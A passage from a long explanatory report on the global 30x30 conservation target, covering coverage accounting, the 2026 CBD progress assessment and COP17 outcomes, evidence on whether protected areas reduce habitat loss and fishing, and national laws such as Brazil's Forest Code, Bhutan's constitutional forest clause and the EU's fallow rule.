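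In calculating the 27.5 percent figure, PBL assumed that every government would keep its pledge, and would do so by 2030 even if it had set a later date. By PBL's estimates, coverage would have to grow by 11.8 percentage points this decade, compared with 2.3 in the last. PBL also assumed that countries without a numerical pledge would not expand their coverage. This tends to make the figure too low, since some of them have surely created reserves since 2020, but missed pledges could easily have a larger effect.

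The pledges look much worse at sea, though coastal countries are only partly to blame. If each conserved exactly 30 percent of its own waters, only 12 percent of the ocean would be conserved. Existing commitments already come close to that, covering about 28 percent of national waters if coverage of the high seas stays at 1.5 percent. Most of the missing area is therefore in the high seas, which no government owns. Governments can now fill the gap by creating reserves there together under the treaty they concluded in 2023, or by conserving far more than 30 percent of their own waters.

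### How coverage can rise without new protection

A government can increase its coverage by protecting more land or by counting land that somebody already looks after. Canada does both. Immerzeel and colleagues quote a national target that describes a programme in which the Canadian government and private donors pay to conserve privately owned land. The programme conserved more than 2,400 square kilometres in its first four years, about 0.02 percent of the country. The groundwater rules in Nova Scotia's North Tyndal Protected Water Area were already 29 years old when Canada began counting the area as an OECM in 2018.

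An invented country of 100,000 square kilometres shows how much difference recognition can make. The areas are in square kilometres:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected areas | 17,000 | 18,000 |
| Army training grounds recognised as OECMs | 0 | 3,000 |
| Water catchments recognised as OECMs | 0 | 4,000 |
| Community forests recognised as OECMs | 0 | 5,000 |
| Coverage | 17% | 30% |

Coverage rose by 13 percentage points, but only one of those points came from new protection. The army, the water companies and the villagers manage the other 12,000 square kilometres exactly as they did in 2022. Counting this land may be legitimate. If it does conserve nature, the old figure of 17 percent was too low and the new one is more accurate. But wildlife gained only 1,000 square kilometres of newly protected habitat in four years, not 13,000.

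Many governments plan to use OECMs to reach 30 percent. In PBL's study, 73 percent of Parties mention them in their national targets, and the CBD Secretariat reports that at least 40 Parties are identifying OECMs or setting up a system to recognise them. The Secretariat's draft calls the lack of national laws for recognising OECMs "a major barrier" to reaching 30 percent, because "effectively conserved" land cannot be counted without them. The lack of such laws limits the reported percentage much more than it limits conservation, since the draft describes the land as already conserved.

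Indigenous and traditional territories could have a far larger effect on the total. In the foreword to the Campaign for Nature's assessment, Danny Faure, a former president of Seychelles, writes that they could cover more than a third of the world's land. If governments counted all of that land, they would reach 30 percent without creating new reserves or even counting existing parks. Recognition could give communities a stronger defence against miners and loggers, but a government could raise its percentage by the same amount without giving the people who live in a territory any legal claim to it.

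### The UN's score for Target 3

On 15 October 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the first official assessment of the whole framework, CBD's *State of Biodiversity Action* (2026), which compares governments' plans and reports with all 23 targets. Dwyer (2026) reported in *COP17* that the world is falling short on 22 of them. The UN's launch summary, *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (CBD, 2026), describes current pledges on Target 3 as "well short" of the goal.

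The report gives Target 3 a score of 0.38 out of 1. CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) explains how the secretariat built the scores. Half of each score comes from indicators such as coverage. The other half comes from governments' ratings of their own progress, adjusted for how much of the global target their national targets address. A further percentage, for how many Parties supplied numerical data, is not part of the formula. The results for Target 1, which is about planning the use of land and sea, make a useful comparison:

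| | Target 3 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the global target national targets address | 48% | 47% |
| National targets that governments rate as achieved or on track | 50% | 49% |
| Result on the indicators | 25% | 50% |
| Parties that supplied numerical data | 65% | 44% |
| Overall score | 0.38 | 0.25 |

These scores are hard to explain. Target 1 did twice as well as Target 3 on the indicators and almost equally well on governments' own ratings, yet its overall score is lower. The indicators alone should give Target 1 a score of 0.25, so the other half of the formula must have added nothing. For Target 3 the indicators give 0.125, so the other half must have added about 0.25. A difference of one percentage point in each of the first two rows seems to have changed the score by a quarter of the whole scale. Target 3's 0.38 is therefore a rough grade at best, since the secretariat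 may have used a cut-off that falls between the two targets or may have made an error.

The 25 percent figure is an average of scores for different kinds of indicator, and most of the underlying trends were not clearly improving. Dwyer describes it as the distance the world has travelled toward the target, which can mislead because governments have reached about 20 of the 30 percent on land, or two-thirds of the way.

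The secretariat's June draft divides Target 3 into 11 elements and gives the share of Parties whose national targets address each one at least to some extent. Seventy-eight percent of Parties address conserving land, and 75 percent of those with a coast address conserving the sea. Fewer address effective management (57 percent), protecting the most important places (43 percent), equitable governance (37 percent), the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities (33 percent), or whether the use of natural resources is consistent with conservation (26 percent). The last figure may be low partly because some countries ban such use altogether.

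Governments also report very little about the elements that most of them left out. According to the CBD Secretariat's draft, none of the indicators that governments submitted covered Indigenous rights or sustainable use within reserves. The Campaign for Nature reports that fewer than 7 percent of protected and conserved areas have a reported assessment of how well they are managed. A government could therefore submit complete figures on coverage without revealing that it had ignored Indigenous land claims in all of its new reserves.

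In PBL's study, 47 percent of Parties in the Americas mention Indigenous and traditional territories in their national targets, compared with 13 percent in Europe and Central Asia. Part of this gap is reasonable, because many European countries have no Indigenous peoples. But Russia and the Nordic countries do, and Target 3 also covers local communities, which exist everywhere.

The UN report does not assess whether the framework has helped wildlife. Its data come from national reports by 129 of the 196 Parties, many of which set their national targets only between 2023 and 2026. The secretariat considers it too early to detect any change in biodiversity from this work.

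### The missed finance goal

Developed countries missed the goal set in Montreal of providing at least $20 billion a year by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year* reports that support for protected and conserved areas fell from more than $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025. The Campaign for Nature estimates that reaching 30x30 would take another $75 billion to $150 billion a year.

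The wider goal of $200 billion a year from all sources by 2030 is also far off. Governments and others raised $186 billion between 2020 and 2023, less than $50 billion a year, according to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*. The Straits Times reports that the Cali Fund, which Parties set up for companies to pay for using genetic data from nature, had received only about $6,000 by October 2026.

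Drawing a boundary costs little, but paying rangers is a continuing expense. In reports to the CBD Secretariat, governments describe an almost universal shortage of qualified staff. Poorer countries rely heavily on foreign grants, and work can stop when a grant expires. A few governments admit that they could reach 30 percent "on paper" without the staff or management plans to make it meaningful. Late or missing money is likely to affect the quality of reserves more than their area, because a government that has received little help can still announce a park and add its full area to the national total.

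### What governments decided in Yerevan

The Parties met for COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in the second half of October 2026, mainly to review the framework's progress for the first time. According to Carbon Brief, the decision they adopted "notes with deep concern" that they will miss the 2030 targets unless they speed up rapidly, and urges them to show "increased ambition in addressing the gaps".

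Their response, the Yerevan Pathway, is a list of priorities for the years up to 2030. The priorities include reforming subsidies that harm nature, increasing support for developing countries and improving monitoring, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The Pathway sets no new targets, as Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) notes, even though governments now know their pledges are too small.

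The worst arguments were about money, because some developed countries wanted emerging economies to start paying as well. Developing countries had the stronger legal position, since Article 20 of the treaty places the duty on developed countries and lets others take it on voluntarily. But some countries that were poor when governments wrote the treaty in 1992 can now afford to contribute, which gave the donors a practical argument. Under the compromise, joining the list of donors is voluntary, and countries that want to join can "signal interest" in confidential talks before COP18.

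Parties also agreed on criteria for a permanent way to finance conservation after 2030, but they did not create the separate fund that the DRC's delegate had demanded on the last night in Montreal. During the conference, governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new money, a tenth of what developed countries had promised to provide every year. Some of the new money is meant to come from private investors.

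Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on the working rules for a new permanent body on Article 8(j), the part of the treaty that deals with the knowledge and practices of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The body gives these groups a regular place in the convention's work, although governments still make the final decisions.

Conservationists were mostly disappointed. "Every diluted clause, every deferred target, is a step towards irreversible loss", Guido Broekhoven of WWF told reporters before the closing session. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, likewise concluded in *CBD-COP17* (2026) that governments had adopted the important decisions but watered down the stronger commitments. They did finish the main business, whereas COP16 had run so late that too few delegates were left to take decisions and the talks had to resume months later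 in Rome.

COP18 will take place in Quito, Ecuador, in 2028. The Parties are due to review their progress again at COP19, which would meet in 2030 on the usual two-year schedule. That would be too late for governments to create reserves in response before the deadline.

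## What happens inside protected areas

Coverage figures do not show whether reserves benefit the plants and animals in them. Rodrigues and Cazalis (2020), in *The multifaceted challenge of evaluating protected area effectiveness*, point out that researchers can examine three things: the means of protection, such as staff; the mechanisms, such as slower deforestation; and the outcomes for wildlife. Most of the global evidence is about mechanisms, because satellites can detect deforestation but cannot count forest animals such as monkeys.

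### Matched comparisons

From 2001 to 2018 the world lost 12.2 percent of its forest but only 4.1 percent of the forest in protected areas, according to *What is Threatening Forests in Protected Areas?*. Protection probably explains only part of this difference, because governments have often put reserves on high, remote land, where most of the trees would still be standing without protection.

Researchers make the comparison fairer by matching each protected place with an unprotected one that would have been about as attractive to farmers and loggers, judging by features such as slope and distance from the nearest city. They then compare what happened to the two.

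Take an invented region with 1,000 square kilometres of forest in a reserve and another 1,000 outside it. After 20 years, these are the losses:

| | In the reserve | Outside the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Hill forest | 9 of 900 km² (1%) | 4 of 200 km² (2%) |
| Lowland forest | 15 of 100 km² (15%) | 160 of 800 km² (20%) |
| All forest | 24 of 1,000 km² (2.4%) | 164 of 1,000 km² (16.4%) |

In a plain comparison, the reserve seems to have saved 140 square kilometres of forest, because it lost 24 and would have lost 164 at the overall rate outside. But 90 percent of the reserve is hill forest, which farmers mostly leave alone anyway. A matched comparison uses separate outside rates for hill forest and lowland. At those rates, the reserve would have lost 18 square kilometres of hill forest and 20 of lowland, or 38 in total. It lost 24, so protection saved 14 square kilometres, a tenth of the first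 estimate.

Real estimates of the effect of protection also shrink when researchers compare reserves with similar unprotected land. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss*, first compared strips of land on either side of reserve boundaries. In 2019, the share of habitat that people had converted was 13.7 percentage points lower inside. When the researchers matched about a million sample squares in reserves with similar unprotected squares, the difference was only 4.2 points. The two comparisons cover different land, so location may not fully explain why the second difference is smaller.

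Matching can only account for mapped features. Two valleys may have the same slope and the same roads, but one could have better soil or a more determined local community. Farmers who move from the reserve to the matched land also make protection look better than it is. Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026) describes randomised trials as the most robust way to establish causes. Such trials would avoid the problem of unmapped differences, but governments do not choose national parks at random.

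Most studies use one of four designs:

| Design | What researchers compare | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same place before and after protection | Anything else that changed, such as rainfall or crop prices |
| Inside and outside | Protected and unprotected places | Differences that existed before protection |
| Matched | Protected places and similar unprotected ones | Differences that nobody mapped |
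| Before–after control–intervention | The change in protected places and the change in similar unprotected ones | Other events that affected only one of the two; many places also lack data from before protection |

### Habitat on land

*A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) compared 12,315 reserves in 152 countries with similar unprotected land. It tracked human pressure from 1995 to 2010 using an index of population density, cropland and night-time lights. On average, the reserves did not slow the growth in pressure.

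The average combines opposite results from different regions. Pressure grew more slowly in reserves than on matched land in North America, Australasia, and Europe and northern Asia, but faster in the tropical parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas. In sub-Saharan Africa, cropland expanded almost twice as fast inside reserves as on matched land.

Earlier studies had been more encouraging, but most looked only at forests, which are easy to monitor by satellite. When Geldmann and colleagues repeated the analysis for forest reserves in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, they also found that protection helped. The worst failures seem to be in grassland and savannah, where fewer researchers had looked. *Identifying global hotspots of agricultural expansion into non-forest ecosystems* supports this. Reserves contain much less grassland, shrubland and wetland than forest, yet farmers converted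 4 to 6 million hectares of these habitats inside reserves, compared with 1 to 8 million hectares of protected forest.

Geldmann and colleagues suggest that protection can make things worse if a new park takes away a local community's authority to keep outsiders off its land and the government then sends too few rangers. Alternatively, planners may have placed reserves where they knew farmers were about to arrive, for reasons that do not appear on any map. In that case the matched land faced less pressure from the start, and the comparison makes the reserves look less effective than they were. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The index also omits hunting and invasive species, so it is only a partial guide to what happened to the wildlife.

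Li and colleagues used much finer data, from satellite images with a resolution of 30 metres. They searched 162,146 reserves for land that had lost its forest or that people had turned into buildings, cropland or pasture. They report in their summary that 1.14 million square kilometres of habitat, three times the area of Japan, "had been altered between 2003 and 2019" across 73 percent of the reserves.

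This overstates the losses in those years. The 1.14 million square kilometres is the total converted area in 2019, and reserves that existed in 2003 already contained 0.41 million of it. Some of the rest lies in reserves that governments created later, possibly on land that farmers had already cleared. The 73 percent also includes every reserve with any loss, so a park with one small field counts the same as one that lost most of its forest. The converted land made up 5.55 percent of the reserves' area.

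The matched comparison better shows what protection achieved. Reserves lost about 33 percent less habitat than similar unprotected land. They were best at limiting cropland, which expanded 53 percent less, and worst at limiting pasture, which expanded only 9 percent less. Forest loss was 34 percent lower.

Li and colleagues also compared the change in losses after governments created the reserves with the trend at similar sites. Protection slowed construction and the growth in the share of habitat lost, but it did not reduce the total area lost, and in most groups of reserves the area of forest lost increased. The study therefore suggests that reserves prevent either a third of forest loss or hardly any, depending on the comparison used. Reserves do seem to lose less habitat than comparable land, but governments cannot count on a new reserve to stop forest losses already under way.

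The evidence is most consistent for Africa. Li's study also found that reserves in eastern and southern Africa did no better than matched land, mainly because of new cropland. The two studies used different data and covered different years, so their agreement about Africa is more convincing than either global average.

### Animals in the reserves

Even a well-protected lake can lose its birds because of a dam upstream. To find out whether protection helps wildlife, researchers have to count the animals, preferably both before and after the area is protected.

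In *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps*, Wauchope, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the before–after control–intervention design to such counts for 27,055 waterbird populations at 1,506 protected areas. Each population was one species at one site. Suppose the ducks on a lake decline from 100 to 80 after it becomes a reserve, while those on a similar unprotected lake decline from 100 to 50. Someone who compared only the reserve's counts before and after protection would conclude that protection had harmed the ducks, when it had probably helped them.

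These mistakes were common. Before-and-after comparisons gave a different answer from the full design for 37 percent of populations, and inside-and-outside comparisons did so for 50 percent. Many older studies of wildlife in reserves used one of these simpler designs, so their results may overstate or understate the effect of protection.

In the main analysis of 7,313 populations, protection helped 27 percent and harmed 21 percent. Wauchope and colleagues could detect no effect for 48 percent, and their models failed for the rest. Of the populations with no detectable effect, 85 percent were growing or had no clear trend, so that result is not necessarily bad news. Some of the harm may have been a side effect of helping other birds. For example, managers might keep the water at a level that suits rare waders but not common ducks.

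The study probably underestimates the benefits of protection. Volunteers tend to stop counting at a wetland once a farmer has drained it, so the data include few drained wetlands, and the study doesn't count preventing drainage as a benefit of reserves. The data also overrepresent common species, which cope better with damaged habitat.

Research on other species is similarly mixed. *Mixed effects of a national protected area network* followed 638 species in Finland, from mammals to phytoplankton, over four decades and found that only a small proportion clearly benefited, mostly by declining more slowly. *Effectiveness of protected areas in conserving tropical forest birds* compared protected forests with similar unprotected ones in eight regions with many threatened species. The protected forests did not have more bird species overall, but they had more forest specialists, threatened birds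 and birds found nowhere else. In unprotected forests, birds with wider ranges had replaced them.

The most optimistic figures come from *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024), which combined 186 studies of conservation projects. The studies contained 665 trials, each comparing a measure of biodiversity with what would have happened without the project. The project improved biodiversity in 45.4 percent of trials and slowed its decline in another 20.6 percent. Biodiversity declined more than it would have without the project in a further 20.6 percent, and in most of the rest it improved, but by less.

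The two-thirds success rate is for conservation in general, and only 38 percent of the studies were about protected areas. Langhammer and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, which let them compare results for groups as different as corals and birds. Protected areas had an average effect of 1.41, compared with 7.07 for controlling invasive and other problematic species. Both helped on average, but killing the rats on an island may do more for its seabirds than declaring a reserve.

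The sample also favours well-run projects. Each trial required somebody to measure the wildlife over time, which is unlikely in a park without staff, and half of the studies took place in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Langhammer and colleagues found little sign that journals had favoured positive results, but their test cannot account for parks that nobody studied. Jonas Geldmann co-wrote this study as well as the less positive ones on human pressure and waterbirds, so the difference in results is not due to opposing groups of scientists.

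### Trawling in European reserves

At sea, a reserve's rules may prohibit little or nothing. *Elevated trawling inside protected areas undermines conservation outcomes* (Dureuil, Boerder and colleagues, 2018) examined 727 marine protected areas in the European Union. Commercial trawlers, which drag nets through the water or along the seabed, worked in 59 percent of them. On average, trawling was at least 1.4 times as intense inside the reserves as outside.

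This comparison shows that protected status had not kept trawlers out. It does not show that protection attracts them, because the comparison was not matched, and fish and fishing crews may prefer the same waters that conservationists wanted to protect. Kristina Boerder, one of the scientists, told Dalhousie University (2018) that marine reserves need minimum standards that exclude trawling, like the safety standards for food and cars.

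Much of this fishing is legal. Seguin and Mouillot report in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that 80 percent of the EU's marine protected areas do not prohibit industrial activities. France claims to protect more than 33 percent of its waters, but Seguin and Mouillot consider only 4 percent effectively protected, nearly all of it around overseas territories. In June 2025 France announced that it would ban bottom trawling in 4 percent of the waters around mainland France, but trawling was already illegal in almost all of that area because of its depth.

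### Satellite detection of fishing

Until recently, researchers mostly tracked fishing boats through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a safety system in which ships broadcast their positions. Many boats do not have to use it, and a captain who wants to fish illegally can switch it off. Radar satellites can detect boats that are not broadcasting. They send pulses toward the sea and record the reflections, and AI models then pick out the fishing vessels. The method misses boats shorter than 15 metres and many of those between 15 and 30 metres.

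On the same day in July 2025, *Science* published two papers that used this method. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, by Jennifer Raynor and colleagues, found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when satellites passed over, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, by Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, found industrial fishing in 47 percent of coastal marine reserves.

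The main reason for the difference is that the teams studied different reserves. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*, Raynor's team chose 1,380 reserves that ban industrial fishing and had enough radar images to examine 455 of them closely. Seguin's team covered 6,021 coastal reserves, according to Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*, and many of those allow fishing. GIJN, a site for investigative journalists, says in an article about Raynor's study that the broader sample had about eight times as many detections.

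The headline figures also measure different things. A reserve can count toward Seguin's 47 percent even if satellites rarely detected a vessel there, but a few vessels hardly affect Raynor's average density. Satellites detected at least one fishing vessel in 75 percent of Raynor's 455 reserves between 2017 and 2021, so the strict reserves would look worse than the ordinary ones by Seguin's measure. But vessels were present on more than half of the observed days in just seven of the reserves, which suggests that most visits were isolated.

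UC Santa Barbara reports that the share of reserves with no detections rose from 25 to 42 percent when the team added reserves with as few as one satellite image, and describes this as further evidence that fishing is rare. This evidence is weak because a single satellite pass is likely to miss a boat that visits once a month.

Neither team has shown that bans keep the boats away. Sara Orofino, who worked on Raynor's study, said the reserves might be in places where industrial vessels had little reason to go. Seguin and colleagues found evidence for this, as a reserve's size and remoteness explained the presence of fishing vessels better than its management category did. Seguin and Mouillot conclude that governments often put reserves where hardly anyone fishes.

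However, Seguin's team used IUCN categories, which record what managers intend to do, while Raynor's team used a classification that takes account of a reserve's regulations. If many of the reserves in a strict IUCN category have weak rules, Seguin's analysis will make protection look less important than it is. Seguin and Mouillot accept that fewer industrial vessels enter reserves that ban all extraction. A study that matched each of these reserves with unprotected waters of similar depth, remoteness and productivity would be a better test of whether the bans keep vessels out.

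Both studies involved groups with an interest in the subject. Pristine Seas, a National Geographic programme that promotes marine reserves, funded Raynor's study, and the ocean conservation group BLOOM took part in Seguin's. The two teams agree that AIS alone is inadequate, since it missed almost 90 percent of the vessels that radar detected in the strict reserves and 67 percent of those in the broader sample.

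The 100 largest marine reserves contain about 90 percent of the total reserve area, so the number of reserves with fishing in them is a poor measure of how much of the sea is protected. Inside Climate News' *New Research Finds Most of the World's Largest Marine Protected Areas* reports that about a third of the area of these 100 reserves is fully or highly protected. Another third allows destructive activities such as mining or industrial fishing, and governments had not yet put any conservation measures into effect in a further quarter.

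Even a perfectly enforced fishing ban might only move the boats elsewhere. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major goals for ocean protection and fisheries should have one scorecard* (2026) describes a proposal by Boris Worm and colleagues to assess progress on ocean reserves and fisheries management together. A country could then no longer claim success for its reserves while its fleet overfished the rest of its waters.

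### Why some reserves work better

Strict rules usually help protect habitat. Li and colleagues found that people had converted 4.0 percent of the habitat in national parks and stricter reserves (IUCN categories I and II), compared with 8.0 percent in categories III to VI. This comparison was unmatched, so some of the difference could be due to strict reserves being more remote. Strict nature reserves also did best in the matched comparison, but natural monuments, a looser category, came second, ahead of national parks. Wilderness areas did worse than expected.

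The effect of strict rules is clearer in the core of the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah that farmers are clearing quickly. In a matched study, *The Role of Protected Areas in the Avoidance of Anthropogenic Conversion*, strict reserves prevented the conversion of about 25 percent of their land, while reserves that allow sustainable use prevented only about 3 percent. Strict reserves made up 15 percent of the protected area there, but at those rates they accounted for nearly 60 percent of the habitat saved. A government could therefore add many looser reserves and save little extra savannah.

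However, researchers disagree on what "strict" means. *Effect of reserve protection level and governance on tree cover loss* counts categories III and IV as strict, while Li and colleagues do not. According to the same paper, the effects of both the rules and the type of governance depend heavily on context.

Indigenous control can work as well as strict rules, or better. In Li's matched comparison, protected areas on Indigenous lands reduced habitat loss more than any other group, including the strict reserves, and were especially good at limiting forest loss in the Amazon. Geldmann's explanation for failed parks may partly explain this, since people with secure rights to their land have a reason to keep loggers out and the authority to do it.

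Li and colleagues studied only Indigenous lands that overlap with protected areas, so their results do not show how territories without that status are doing. Indigenous lands were less successful in some habitats, such as temperate broadleaf forests. In the matched comparison, areas conserved by other local communities did worse than sustainable-use reserves. When Li and colleagues combined Indigenous lands with these community areas in their analysis of changes over time, protection reduced the share of habitat lost by 1.52 percentage points, compared with 0.59 in areas under governments and other bodies. The matched results do not support taking that combined figure as evidence that any kind of local control works.

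Staff and money matter too, although their effects are hard to measure. Langhammer and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of protected areas to shortages of both. Mongabay's *Only 6.5% of global forests are adequately protected, study finds* (2021) reports that a lack of funding for monitoring and enforcement can be especially damaging in large forest reserves. In the waterbird study, a bird population was on average 9 percentage points more likely to benefit in a large reserve managed for waterbirds than in a small one without such management. Management probably accounted for most of that difference, since the evidence that size helped was weak.

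Geldmann and colleagues had scores from the most widely used assessment of management, the Management Effectiveness Tracking Tool, for only 407 of their 12,315 reserves, or about 3 percent. The scores did not predict which reserves had resisted human pressure. This could mean that management makes little difference, but they think it more likely that the scores measure management poorly, since other studies have linked staff and money to better results. Reserves did better in countries with higher levels of human development. A well-funded park may still fail if the courts and police around it are corrupt.

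Fewer than 7 percent of protected and conserved areas have a reported assessment of their management, according to the Campaign for Nature. Satellites could provide some of the missing information cheaply. The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* argues that captains will be less inclined to fish illegally if they are more likely to be caught. This is plausible for large vessels, provided a country has patrol boats to pursue them. But satellite radar cannot detect a small boat with a net or a hunter under the trees.

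Many animals have to be counted on the ground, and researchers must start counting before a reserve exists if they are to measure what protection changed. Reserves also take time to work. Li and colleagues found that protection took one to six years to consistently slow habitat loss, so a park created in 2029 will add to a country's coverage in 2030 but may not yet have saved much habitat.

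## Laws that fix a share of land for nature

Protection can take years to slow habitat loss, so a reserve's value depends on how long the law protecting it lasts. Target 3 is not binding, but Brazil, Bhutan, the European Union and the United States have set their own fixed percentages, each in a different kind of law.

| | Share reserved | Legal form | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
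| Brazil | 20 to 80 percent of each rural property | Act of Congress | Congress | In force, with much of the restoration duty cancelled |
| Bhutan | 60 percent of the country under forest | Constitution | Three-quarters of Parliament, with the king's assent | In force |
| European Union | 4 percent of a farm's arable land | Condition for farm subsidies | European Parliament and member governments | Repealed in 2024 |
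| United States | 30 percent of land and waters | Executive order | The president alone | Revoked in 2025 |

### Brazil's legal reserve

Brazil's Forest Code requires rural landowners to keep native vegetation on a fixed fraction of each property, called the legal reserve. An owner may harvest timber there under an approved plan but cannot turn it into pasture or cropland. *Cracking Brazil's Forest Code* (Soares-Filho, Rajão and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 53 percent of the country's native vegetation is on private land, so the rule covers much habitat outside national parks.

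The current code is the Brazilian government's *Lei nº 12.651, de 25 de maio de 2012* (2012). Article 12 sets the fractions, which depend on the vegetation and on whether the farm is in the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that covers more than half of Brazil. For a farm of 1,000 hectares they work out as follows:

| Where the farm is | Legal reserve | Must keep | May clear |
|---|---|---|---|
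| Forest in the Legal Amazon | 80% | 800 ha | 200 ha |
| Savannah in the Legal Amazon | 35% | 350 ha | 650 ha |
| Anywhere else in Brazil | 20% | 200 ha | 800 ha |

A farm with a lot of riverbank or steep ground may have to keep more than the required share of its land under native vegetation, because a separate rule protects those areas. The required shares reflect politics as much as ecology. The Cerrado savannah extends across the boundary of Brazil's Legal Amazon, and Cerrado farms inside the boundary must keep 35 percent of their land under native vegetation, while those outside must keep only 20 percent.

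Article 12 also allows a state with an approved zoning plan to lower the 80 percent requirement to 50 percent if public reserves and recognised Indigenous territories cover more than 65 percent of the state. Creating a new park or recognising an Indigenous territory could therefore allow private owners elsewhere in the state to clear more forest.

To enforce the fractions, officials need to know who owns the land. The code created a national register in which owners draw their property boundaries and mark the legal reserve on a satellite image. When government satellites later detect a clearing, officials can look up whose farm it is on and work out whether enough vegetation remains. Banks cannot give farm loans to unregistered owners, which gives owners a strong reason to register but not to obey the rest of the code. Owners supply the information themselves, and state agencies have finished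 checking only a small part of it. Some people have used the register to claim public forest as their own.

### The 2012 amnesty

Many owners had cleared far more than the old code allowed. When Congress replaced that code in 2012, it kept the percentages but excused small properties that had fallen short by 22 July 2008. These properties, which could be as large as 440 hectares in parts of the Amazon, only had to keep the native vegetation they still had on that date.

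Suppose two neighbours in the Amazon forest each own 400 hectares. One obeyed the law and kept 320 hectares of forest. The other had cleared all but 100 hectares by 2008 and should have restored 220. After the amnesty, the first still has to keep 320 hectares, but the second has to keep only 100. Landowners who expect another amnesty therefore have a good reason to clear land before it comes.

Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated that the amnesty and other changes in the new code cut the area that owners had to restore from 50 million hectares to 21 million, a reduction almost the size of Italy. Legal reserves make up 78 percent of the 21 million hectares, and riverbanks and similar places the rest. The new code also left 88 million hectares of native vegetation that owners could legally clear, because it doesn't protect vegetation beyond the required minimum share.

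Wildlife probably lost less than 29 million hectares of future habitat, since owners had ignored the old duty for decades and many would have continued to. But some of the loss was in places with little habitat to spare, such as the Atlantic Forest, which farms and cities have mostly replaced. There, the amnesty excused the owners of 1.45 million small properties from restoring 3 million hectares, or about two hectares each, according to a study summarised by the Re Soil Foundation. The study attributes the amnesty to the political influence of agribusiness, although the owners it counted were small ones, whose hardship was the most sympathetic argument for an amnesty.

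Opponents challenged parts of the new code as unconstitutional, and *A critical analysis of the Native Vegetation Protection Law of Brazil (2012)* (2016) described those disputes as unresolved. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the code, including the amnesty for small properties. Politicians have also tried to lower the percentages directly. The Brazilian Senate's *Projeto de Lei do Senado nº 390, de 2013* (2013) would have reduced the legal reserve in the Amazonian state of Rondônia to 50 percent. The bill did not become law, and the Brazilian Senate's *Código Florestal* (2025), which includes amendments up to July 2025, still contains the 80 percent requirement.

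Loggers and farmers have removed about 77 million of the Amazon biome's original 390 million hectares of forest, so roughly 80 percent is still standing. Much of that forest is on public land or in Indigenous territories, so the figure does not show that owners are obeying the 80 percent rule. The medium and large properties that grow most of the Amazon's crops often have less forest than the rule requires, and their owners can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

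Full compliance with Brazil's Forest Code would reduce the country's farming only slightly. Soterroni and colleagues (2018) modelled land use up to 2050 and found that rigorous enforcement would prevent a net loss of 53.4 million hectares of forest and other native vegetation. Cropland would be only 4 percent smaller than without the code, and the cattle herd 8 percent smaller. However, the model assumes that ranchers raise 56 percent more cattle per hectare over four decades. The national figures also don't show the burden on individual landowners. A rancher who can use only 200 of 1,000 hectares bears most of the cost of that farm's reserve, while the benefits go to other people and to wildlife such as jaguars.

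### Bhutan's forest clause

Article 5 of Bhutan's 2008 constitution, reprinted in *Location and Global Significance*, requires the government to keep at least 60 percent of the country "under forest cover for all time". No country had put a figure like this in its constitution before.

Forest covers nearly 70 percent of Bhutan, according to *Country Forestry Trend* (2026), a briefing from AFoCO, an intergovernmental forestry organisation in Asia. Cover was already well above 60 percent when the constitution was written, so the clause did not require anyone to plant trees or give up farmland. Bhutan could still lose up to 3,800 square kilometres of forest, about a seventh of the total, without falling below the 60 percent minimum.

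Bhutan also gives up little by keeping its remaining forest. It has fewer than a million people, and much of the land is too steep to farm. Forestry contributes only about 2 percent of GDP, and companies or the state manage just 7.3 percent of the forest commercially. The country's main export is hydroelectric power, which benefits from wooded slopes that hold soil and release water slowly. Community forestry programmes also give villages a role in looking after the forest, as Bhutan's JSW School of Law notes.

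AFoCO reports that new infrastructure and economic modernisation are increasing the demand for land. The clause will constrain the government only if forest cover falls close to 60 percent, and nobody knows how well it would work then. It also measures forest cover rather than habitat. Developers could clear the warm lowland forests, which have many species found nowhere else in the country, while conifer forest at higher altitudes kept the national figure above 60 percent. The clause also doesn't directly protect snow leopards, which live mostly above the treeline.

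### The European Union's 4 percent

The European Union attaches environmental conditions to its farm subsidies. One condition, GAEC 8, required farms to devote a minimum share of their arable land to "non-productive" areas and features such as fallow strips, hedges and ponds. Its main purpose was to help wildlife on farms, according to the regulation's preamble on EU Monitor. The rule took effect in 2023, with exemptions for small farms and those that were mostly grassland.

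Governments could offer farmers three ways to comply, according to the legal text on Eurlexa. On a farm with 100 hectares of arable land, the simplest was to leave 4 hectares unproductive. The farmer could instead join a paid scheme covering 7 hectares, or leave 3 hectares unproductive and grow the equivalent of 4 hectares of certain crops without pesticides. Peas and beans counted in full, but each hectare of catch crops, which farmers sow between main crops to protect the soil, counted as only 0.3 hectares. A farmer who relied on catch crops would need more than 13 hectares of them.

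Hardly any farms ever had to follow the fallow rule in full. For 2023 the EU let governments suspend it so that farmers could grow more food after Russia invaded Ukraine. In early 2024, farmers in many countries blocked roads with tractors. Their complaints included low prices, cheap imports, paperwork and the fallow rule, which politicians could remove quickly.

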